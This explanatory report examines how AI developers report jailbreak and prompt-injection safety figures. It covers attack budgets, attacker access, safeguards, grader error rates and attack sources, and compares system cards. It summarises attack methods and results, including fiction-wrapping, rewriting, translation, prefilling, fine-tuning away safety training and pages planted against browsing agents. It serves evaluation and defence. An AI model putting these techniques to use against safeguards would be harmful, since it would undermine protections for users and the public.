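Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two jailbreak methods reversed when they changed the methods' budgets. They tested both methods on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using 50 harmful requests. One method, DeepInception, wraps a request in layers of fiction, while the other repeatedly rephrases it.

| Budget on Vicuna-7B | DeepInception | Rewriting |
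|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response per request) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses per request) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The number of responses can't explain the whole change, because the revised budget also removed four of rewriting's five starting points, and each revision depends on what came before it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact gaps could shift in another run. The revised budget also didn't equalize the total number of calls, since rewriting makes additional calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

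The rewriting column matters most for a developer's safety figure. The same model looks four times as resistant when the attacker gets one search as when it gets five. Both tests use the same general method against the same requests, so a statement containing only "automated rewriting, up to five rounds" would fit either one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the limit on responses, the number of separate searches, the stopping rule, and calls to any other models or tools.

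Their other experiment used no jailbreak. They sent each of the 50 requests, word for word, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with the default amount of randomness in its replies. With one reply per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, the automated graders counted at least one success on between 50% and 100% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

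A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different reply. If each request had a 0.7% chance of getting a harmful reply each time it was sent, sending every request 100 times would produce at least one harmful reply for about half of them. Sending each of the 50 requests once would produce none about 70% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, but a developer that tests each request once can't rule out the same problem in a newer model.

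The experiment also suggests that if a jailbreak method gets five responses per request, the tester should send the plain request five times as a control. Otherwise, a reader can't tell how much of the success came from the jailbreak and how much from asking again.

### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero needs a budget and a sample size more than any other result does. Suppose the true success rate is *p* and testers make *n* independent trials. They will see no successes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

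*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With a higher true rate than that, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely.

For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the bound is 2.3%. Professional red-teamers' attacks had 10 attempts at each scenario, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests, so it would be wrong to count all 1,290 attempts as trials and claim a bound of 0.23%. Attacks might succeed on every attempt in a few scenarios that the test did not include. The safe bound is therefore 2.3% for single attempts as well as for scenarios.

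A developer could write, "The attacker succeeded in 0 of 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each (95% upper bound: 2.3% of such scenarios)." The bound is limited to "such scenarios" because Anthropic curated the 129 environments, and it applies to real browsing only if they resemble what agents meet there. It also doesn't apply to an attacker with 200 attempts. A developer that wanted to claim a rate below 1% would need about 300 scenarios without a successful attack.

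Gray Swan's automated attacker failed in all 150 attempts on each cyber task, but nobody can calculate a bound on its success rate for tasks in general without knowing how many tasks there were. For any one task, if attempts were independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt would produce 150 straight failures about 22% of the time. With the same 1% chance, an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The 16 hours at 10a Labs can't be used in the formula unless someone counted the attempts.

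### Attackers who get caught

Developers can object that allowing an attacker many attempts is unrealistic. Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its adaptive prompt injection tests "deliberately permissive", partly because real attackers are more likely to be detected if they keep trying. If a company closes accounts after a few flagged requests, a figure for 200 attempts might not apply to any real attacker.

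Detection can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding, and each failure has a probability *d* = 10% of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or lose the account succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*), or about 9%. Without detection, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Detection helps much less if the attacker can easily open new accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of success rises from 9% to 62%.

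A small budget is the right assumption when the defender sees every attempt, acts before the attacker can make many more, and can keep the attacker out afterward. The attacker must also have nowhere else to practice. A bank's chatbot that serves only verified customers might meet these conditions if the same model isn't available elsewhere with similar instructions. A model with downloadable weights doesn't meet them, because its developer can't watch what people do with their own copies.

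Prompt injection is a hard case for the objection. An attacker can often buy access to the same agent, rehearse on a private account until an attack works, and then use that attack once, so the victim would see only one attempt. Anthropic also points out that a single attack on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 visits would lead to 20 successes on average. A few planted pages would probably work repeatedly while most achieved nothing, since agents running the same model are likely to share its weaknesses.

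A developer that wants to publish only a small-budget figure should have to disclose what share of failed attempts its monitoring flagged, how many flags lead to action and how quickly, and what an attacker must do to get a new account. It should also say whether attackers can practice on the same model elsewhere. The best evidence would be a test with the monitoring on that ended each attack when the real system would have closed the account.

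If the developer lacks that evidence, it can publish results for several budgets and let readers choose the one that fits their situation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve of success against the number of repeated requests. This need not require more testing, because a team that has logged 200 attempts per scenario in order can use that log to count the scenarios in which an attack had succeeded within 1, 10 or 50 attempts.

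## Access: what the attacker can reach and which safeguards are on

An attacker's options on each attempt depend on their access to the model. Someone typing into a chat window can change only the wording of a message, while someone who has downloaded the model can change the model itself. The table lists the main levels of access.

| Level | What the attacker controls or sees | What it makes possible |
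|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Their own messages and the replies | Attacks by hand, against whatever protections the app has |
| Programming interface | The same, through software | Automated search and large numbers of attempts |
| System prompt | The standing instructions a model reads before the conversation | Giving the model a false role or claiming special authority |
| Start of the reply | The first words of the model's answer | Making the model continue as if it had already agreed |
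| Output probabilities | The score the model gives each possible next word | Seeing whether a failed attempt came close |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the attacker's own examples | Weakening or undoing the training that makes the model refuse |
| Full weights | A complete copy of the model | All of the above, with no outside filters and nobody watching |

Levels of access aren't strictly ordered. A company might let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its output probabilities, so a developer should list the specific access the attacker had instead of reporting a single level.

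Nasr and colleagues use a shorter scale in "The Attacker Moves Second". A "whitebox" attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and internal states. A "blackbox (with logits)" attacker can send any input and see the output scores, and a "blackbox (generation only)" attacker sees only the finished output. This scale suited their aim of establishing which attack methods could run at all. But it would group a person at a chat window with a customer who writes the system prompt, and it has no separate category for fine-tuning through a hosted service.

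More access doesn't always make an attack more successful. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's API and recorded the access each attack needed. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. A public jailbreak written for an earlier version then succeeded every time, using only the user's message and about 15 minutes of effort. An attack that also used the system prompt took 45 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. A third, which added control of the start of the reply, took 150 minutes and also succeeded 99.6% of the time.

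If DeepSeek reported only that the attacker "controlled the system prompt and the start of the reply", readers would assume that an attack needed that control to succeed. Developers should therefore state both the most access the testers had and the least access with which an attack succeeded.

The attacker's knowledge of the defense needs its own entry because it doesn't follow from access. Anyone with a chat account can read a published paper about a filter, while someone who has downloaded the weights may know nothing about the filters on the hosted service. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a convention in security research that dates from 1883. Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, also scores an attacker's knowledge separately from the opportunity to reach the product.

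### The tester's access and the attacker's

Testers often have different access from the attackers they stand in for. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that developers give to outside evaluators as black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box evaluator may be able to switch off the safety filters or use a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse, which ordinary users can't do. The paper also defines the levels differently from Nasr and colleagues, who count output probabilities as black-box rather than grey-box access. A developer that wrote only "black-box testing" beside a figure would not tell readers whether the filters were on, whether the model had been trained to refuse, or whether the testers could see output probabilities.

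Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. At the minimal level of information, the evaluator gets a list of the safety measures. At the middle level, the developer also shares the filters' design and the thresholds at which they act. At the highest level, the evaluator can also use the filters directly and see the data used to train the model to refuse. The same three levels would work for describing an attacker's knowledge of the defense, since "knew how the filter works" could mean any of them.

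Extra access helps evaluators learn what a model could do if its protections failed, but the results are easy to misread. In July 2026, the British and American government AI institutes assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with closed American models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that are enabled in the public versions. Those scores measure the models' skills, but they would overstate what a criminal could easily get from the public versions.

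Testers can also have less access than real attackers. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 for a reward, and a private competition produced 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. But participants could not use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about offensive hacking.

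These tests also differed in tasks and testers, so access can't explain the whole difference. Still, the result of zero in 2,000 comes from attackers who had less access in some respects than a paying customer.

### The bare model and the product

Anyone reporting a safety figure also has to state which protections stood between the attacker and the model. Anthropic ran its browser test of Claude Opus 5 both without added safeguards and with its strongest set, "auto mode". Auto mode combines probes, which flag suspicious material before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking.

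| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A developer may have good reasons to report either figure. The results without safeguards show whether training has improved the model, and they matter to customers who build their own browser agent without Anthropic's filters. They also indicate how much protection would remain if an attacker got past the filters. OpenAI has also chosen to test without its production safeguards. The results with auto mode are the ones that apply to people who use it.

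An auto mode user who read "11 of 129" would overestimate the danger, and a company building its own agent on the bare model would underestimate it after reading "0 of 129". The auto mode results also make the four models look almost identical, though attackers broke 81 scenarios on one bare model and 9 on another. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak.

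Neither figure covers people who use Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran this test, with auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, so these people are protected by probes alone. Anthropic left out that configuration to compare the raw model with its safest configuration. The missing result probably lies between 0 and 11 scenarios, but other tests don't narrow it down. In the coding test, probes alone cut the number of scenarios broken on Opus 5 from 13 to 4 out of 40, but the number rose from 8 to 11 on Mythos 5, perhaps by chance.

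The word "safeguards" can cause confusion. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card says near the start that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise, but later says that production safety interventions are disabled in one test, "as elsewhere in this card". Both statements can be true if the first refers to the model's safety training and the second to the filters around it. A developer could avoid this confusion by naming each layer and stating whether it was on.

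One of those layers is the system prompt. In long conversations testing child safety, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99% of the time with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Neither test included the real-time probes. The prompt may not account for the whole 13-point difference, because only the API results include runs without extended thinking.

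Unstated safeguards also complicate comparisons between companies. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. Readers therefore can't tell from the 20.0% how well Sol resists attacks without added safeguards. If it had them, they presumably lowered its rate, so Opus 5's lead would be even larger between the bare models.

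### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The download doesn't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and users can switch off any filters it does include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that malicious users can undo the safety training itself. A refusal rate measured on the hosted service therefore doesn't apply to a downloaded copy.

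Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, measured part of the difference. Anyone who runs a model locally can write the start of its reply, which is called prefilling. A model normally chooses the first word of its answer from a probability distribution that depends only on the request, *P*(*y*₁ | *x*). If the attacker fixes the first *k* words, the model chooses the next one from

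*P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ)

where the *ŷ* are the attacker's words. Safety training often works by making a refusal very likely at the start of the answer. It has much less effect once the answer has begun with agreement.

The researchers used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 styles of prefill in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. As a control, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill. An attempt counted as a success only if two separate graders both rated the answer seriously harmful.

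Without prefilling, most of the six large recent models the paper highlights showed some resistance, though DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. With all the prefills available, the attack's success rate approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Extra attempts can't explain the increase, because the attackers with and without prefilling each had 115. Some of it may come from the variety of the prefills, since the attacker without them repeated the same request each time.

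The control had no hosted filters either, so this was not a direct comparison of a hosted service with a download. A service with good filters would probably have resisted the plain requests better, making the difference larger. Some hosted services also allow prefilling, as DeepSeek's did in the test of V4-Pro.

An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. Developers have tried to make models resist this, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse such protections. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) reports that two publicly available models whose safety training others had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, with no jailbreak and one try per request. He gives no separate figures for the original versions, so these results don't show how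 much the removal changed compliance.

Closed models are vulnerable too if the developer sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how researchers compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. That model is now very old, but a developer that offers fine-tuning today should still state whether its safety figure covers customers who fine-tune the model.

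For open-weight models, the effort needed to remove the safeguards is more informative than a refusal rate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning laborious. A developer could report how many examples and how much computing time its testers needed to remove the safeguards, and how much of the model's ability remained. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind.

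### Different safeguards for different customers

Closed models can also have several access levels at once, because some developers relax safeguards for vetted customers. Like the 5.2 versions, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, and only vetted partners can use Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. That figure doesn't apply to Mythos, which doesn't have those safeguards.

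The figure of 407 out of 410 also doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because ExploitBench measures capability and the runs included no attempt to hide the work from the safeguards. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the model may already have done some of the work.

Opus 5 has a similar arrangement within a single product. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed for defensive research, and businesses can apply for exemptions that allow penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). A complete set of figures for such a model would have to cover several kinds of attacker.

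| Attacker | Protection they face | Useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | All standard safeguards | Jailbreak success with those safeguards on |
| A vetted customer who turns malicious | Vetting, monitoring and any remaining safeguards | How often monitoring detects misuse, and how quickly |
| An outsider who takes over a vetted account | Account security, then the same reduced safeguards | Jailbreak success with the exemptions in place |
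| A thief who steals the weights | Only the model's own training | The cost of removing that training |

Theft is a realistic case for the most capable models. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. However, it did not think such states were making this a priority. A government could not assess that risk from a figure for Fable 5 with all its safeguards on.

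## What three fields leave out: goals, graders and attack sets

Two developers have published different results for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has a 20.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published six weeks later, gives 27.0%.

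If both companies had filled in the three fields, both entries would have listed attacks fixed in advance, 15 attempts, and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Only the safeguards might have differed. The cards disclose other differences.

| | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Attacks in the set | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Competition rounds | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
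| Version of Sol | The public service | Possibly later than the launch version |
| Safeguards on Sol | Possibly some | Not specified |

These results don't identify the cause of the difference. The April attacks may be stronger, or safeguards on the public service may have stopped some attacks in Anthropic's test. Chance could also explain the difference, because Anthropic's 1,130 attacks cover only 28 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible scenarios, the standard error on 20.0% could be as large as 7.6 percentage points.

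The shared benchmark produced two figures for one model, even though employees of both companies helped write the paper on the underlying competition, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian et al., 2026). The paper reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

Readers can compare the two cards by using Sol as a baseline. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, while GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is about three tenths of Sol's in OpenAI's. Comparing these ratios is better than comparing 2.0% with 8.5% directly, but it assumes that both companies tested the same version of Sol and that the difference in attacks changed every model's rate by the same factor.

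### The grader

None of the three fields mentions the grader. In their October 2026 study of eight jailbreak methods, Nguyen and colleagues scored the results for 50 requests and three models with three graders:

- **Keyword matching** counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- **A fine-tuned classifier**, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each reply a risk score and counts anything above 0.5.
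- **A language model**, Qwen3-30B, follows published instructions called StrongREJECT. It scores a refusal as 0. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the published formula turns those ratings into (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8. Again, a score above 0.5 is a success.

| Jailbreak method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
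| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource method translates a request into a language with little training text, then translates the reply back. It ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies that the classifier's selection step had picked for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help anyone commit a crime.

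The graders don't fall into a simple order from lenient to strict. The classifier found far more successes than Qwen3-30B for the translated requests and far fewer for fiction and persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the replies, so they can't confirm that 2.7% is correct. The graders also used different rules to choose among several replies to one request. The models were small and open (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), so the gap may be a different size for a leading model. Still, a statement of adaptivity, turns and access would be identical for all three figures.

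In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four graders the same 596 replies, so that differences between replies could not affect the comparison. Three people had already labeled each reply. Precision is the share of replies the grader marked as successful attacks that people also marked as successful, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader found. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

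| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, built for this task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a developer's own grader should do better. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the models' correct verdicts. A model that apologizes and then helps anyway could get a good safety score from such a grader.

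### How grader errors change a figure

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors. As before, α is the true probability of success. TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected figure is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems actually succeed 50% of the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the grader recognizes 76% of the successful attacks on one system and 90% on the other, and mislabels 16% and 30% of the failed attacks as successes. Reporting only the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

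False positives matter most when the true rate is low, as it is in most published safety figures. *ATTCK-R* (2026) is unusual in reporting its grader's error rates. From 300 conversations labeled by two doctoral students, it estimates a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15%. It concludes that its success rates are accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, a grader with those error rates would give a figure of 12% for a system that never failed, and it would be accurate to within 2.5 points only if the true rate were between about 35% and 54%.

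More attempts make this worse, because testers usually count a goal as reached if the grader flags even one reply. Suppose a grader flags one in a thousand harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. After 200 attempts per goal, it would record a false success on 18% of the goals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real tests. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, a method that samples a large number of replies appeared to have the highest success rate. When the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the grader's precision, it had the lowest.

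On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the graders tested did little better than guessing. People labeled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the result overstates the problem for ordinary use. But accuracy varied with the attack and the model, so a developer can't rely on an error rate that someone else measured on other replies.

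### The source and settings of the attacks

Two testers can both truthfully say they used an "adaptive attacker" and get very different results. *DARWIN* (2026) compares seven attack methods on the same requests with the same grader. A tree search that revises its prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34.5% against GPT-5.5, which makes Sonnet 4.6 look about 20 times as resistant. The paper's own method succeeded 78.5% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 93.7% against GPT-5.5.

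Even naming the attack method leaves many of its settings unspecified. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) ran two methods in many configurations on 100 requests. One method has a language model refine a prompt over up to three rounds, using one of three instruction templates. The other teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code. For each model, they compared the success rate of the best single configuration with the union, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

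| Method and model | Configurations | Best one | Union | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 88% | 19 |
| Refinement, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 93% | 18 |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% | 19 |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% | 33 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% | 26 |

A developer that reports only the best configuration can thus understate a persistent attacker's success rate by 18 to 33 points. One that picks a configuration carelessly can understate it by much more. The 36 versions of the code attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 16% of the time on average, and 15 of them never succeeded. The best version left every letter unchanged, so the "code" was ordinary text.

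These gaps are partly due to the number of attempts. Trying 36 configurations gives the attacker at least 36 chances per request, and repeating the best configuration 36 times might also have raised its total. The grader, the HarmBench classifier, may have contributed too, because it tends to count too many successes and combining the successes from all configurations keeps every false positive. The models are again small and open. So the study is good evidence that settings matter, but the gaps can't be used to correct other figures.

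A model used to select the attacks will tend to look worse when tested on them, and a model trained on similar attacks will tend to look better. Contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied Anthropic's 1,130 attacks, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI guards against the effect of training in its static jailbreak test of Astra by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training.

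### Which further fields are needed

The three fields aren't enough to meet Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions, comparable quantities and valid measurement. Comparability also depends on the goals and on what counts as success, and validity depends on the grader and the actual list of requests.

A list of "harmful" requests can include some that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study whose 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break the policy in question for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on that list is therefore weak evidence of danger.

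The version of the test also matters. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious coding requests and Sonnet 5 refused 92.37%. In the Opus 5 card a few weeks later, Opus 4.8 scored 89.42% on the test of the same name, below Sonnet 5's unchanged 92.37%. Both cards describe 61 malicious prompts with ten runs each, and both attribute changes in older models' results to "evaluation updates". A reader could not tell from the three fields why the models' ranking reversed.

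A model's name can be ambiguous too. In Anthropic's reported prompt injection results for Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier reroutes, as it would for a customer. This fallback is a sensible part of testing the product, but it means the reported figure covers two models.

The evidence supports five more fields. Most of the detail behind them can go in an annex.

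| Field | Beside the figure | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set | The kind of harm, and the name and version of the set | The requests, or a summary if they are dangerous |
| Grader | Who or what graded, the rule for success, and both error rates | Grading instructions, labeled sample, errors by attack |
| Attack source | Who made the attacks and when, and whether the tested model helped select them or trained on them | Each method's settings and results |
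| Model version | The exact version, and any fallback model | Generation settings |
| Sample size | The number of goals or scenarios, with an interval | Results for each goal |

Four of these take almost no work, because a developer has the answers when the test ends, but grader error rates take some. To show with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless replies, people would have to label about 300 of them and find no mistakes. Checking each success by hand is easier when successes are rare. Shade's coding test of Opus 5 produced only about 45 in 8,000 attempts. Labelers would still need to check a sample of the apparent failures to estimate how many successes the grader missed.

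### Whether three fields are enough as a floor

A defender of the shorter rule could reply that it is only a minimum, and that its three fields already reveal the largest differences. Good evidence supports the second point. Switching from static prompts to an adaptive search raised attack success against one published defense from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Anthropic's browser safeguards cut the number of scenarios broken on Opus 4.8 from 81 of 129 to 1. If two developers' statements differ on points like these, readers know not to compare the figures.

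Changing the grader moved one result from 96.0% to 2.7%, a difference of 93 points, which is as large as the effect of adaptivity. Even without keyword matching, which arguably no serious developer would use in 2026, the two remaining graders differ by 60 points. Changing the attack method moved Sonnet 4.6's result by 77 points. The configuration study is weaker evidence against the short rule, since a properly completed attempts field would disclose some of the 18-to-33-point difference.

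The three-field rule is most likely to mislead when two statements have the same three entries. A buyer who saw identical entries beside 20.0% and 27.0% would naturally conclude that attackers had broken one system more often than the other, but both figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three fields can rule out many bad comparisons, but they can't show that a comparison is sound. If a regulator wants figures that buyers can compare, the rule should require the grader and the attack source from the start. It should also require the goal set, model version and sample size, since they add only a few words.

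## What AI developers now state beside their figures

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of the information that would go in the three fields, though readers may have to search a 200-page card to find it. The table applies the fields to seven figures from two September 2026 cards, one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two sets of safeguards. Both companies have since issued cards for newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

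"Stated" means a reader could fill in the field without guessing, and "partly" means some of the answer is missing or in another document.

| Figure | Adaptivity | Turns or attempts | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: share of fixed jailbreak prompts refused | Stated: fixed set | Partly: one score per attack, tries per goal not given | Stated: model alone |
| OpenAI: resistance to adaptive jailbreaks over *n* attempts | Stated: attacker adjusts to replies | Partly: attempts given, limit on turns not | Stated: model alone |
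| OpenAI: 99.79% of indirect prompt injections resisted | Partly: automated attacker, introduced in an earlier card | Partly: an average per query | Partly: hidden instructions, safeguards not specified |
| OpenAI: 8.5% attack success on Gray Swan's benchmark | Stated: collected attacks | Stated: 15 attempts | Partly: safeguards on, but not named |
| Anthropic: 1.0% attack success on Gray Swan's benchmark | Stated: collected attacks | Stated: 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Stated: general classifiers on, injection safeguards off |
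| Anthropic: 90.3% of malicious coding requests refused | Partly: fixed prompts, origin not given | Stated: ten runs per prompt | Stated: standard system prompt, no added safeguards |
| Anthropic: 85.71% of malicious computer tasks refused | Partly: fixed tasks, origin not given | Absent | Stated: no added safeguards |

Developers state 12 of the 21 entries, partly state eight and omit one. They do best on access and worst on turns and attempts. The omitted entry is the number of attempts at each task. It was probably one, since 85.71% is exactly 96 of the 112 tasks in the test, but readers shouldn't have to work this out from a percentage.

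Even a stated condition can be confusing. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as the model with "more permissive safeguards", but a few pages later describes it as having none. In the chapter on agents, the company uses the names Mythos and Fable interchangeably except where it distinguishes them. There, "Mythos 5.1" means the model reached through the developer interface without a system prompt. Because the name covers several levels of protection, a figure for Mythos 5.1 needs its safeguards listed beside it.

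The table leaves out Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, so it doesn't represent the whole industry. Some of their documents also cover a different subject, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is about severe risks from a model's capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. A model can score low on such a test and still be easy to jailbreak. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from the company now called SpaceXAI, does assess malicious use. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several, so any figure for it should also come with the mode used.

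A competitor's card gives resistance figures for some of these developers' models. Anthropic reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant rival model on Gray Swan's benchmark. As with the rivals in the Opus 5 card, Gemini's public service may have had extra safeguards. The same chart includes the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, but Gray Swan did not test it in the scenarios where an agent operates a graphical interface. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in those scenarios, so Qwen's overall rate may understate its vulnerability.

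### The jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports running two kinds of jailbreak test on Astra without its production safeguards. The company says these tests measure only one layer of protection, and that classifiers in the product make a jailbreak much harder.

For the first test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of the attackers was GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports the share that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. If Astra had only learned to recognize patterns in prompts from the attackers it trained against, it should have done noticeably worse on that half.

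Using a held-out attacker doesn't correct for the choice of older models as targets. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. If the attackers had kept only prompts that worked on Sol, Sol would fail on all of them, while a new model that was equally resistant on average but had different weak points would refuse many. OpenAI doesn't describe its selection as that strict, but the gap between Sol and Astra could still be partly due to the choice of targets. Testing with prompts written against Astra would show how large that effect is.

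The second test comes closer to that. Its attackers hold a conversation with the model, read its answers and change their strategy over several turns. These attackers were also held out of training and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from the ones used in it. The score depends on a budget of *n* attempts:

defender success at *n* = share of cases in which all *n* attacks fail

OpenAI's worst-case score counts a single harmful answer in *n* attempts as a complete failure. OpenAI plots the score against the number of attempts, so readers worried about persistent attackers can see how the model does when *n* is large.

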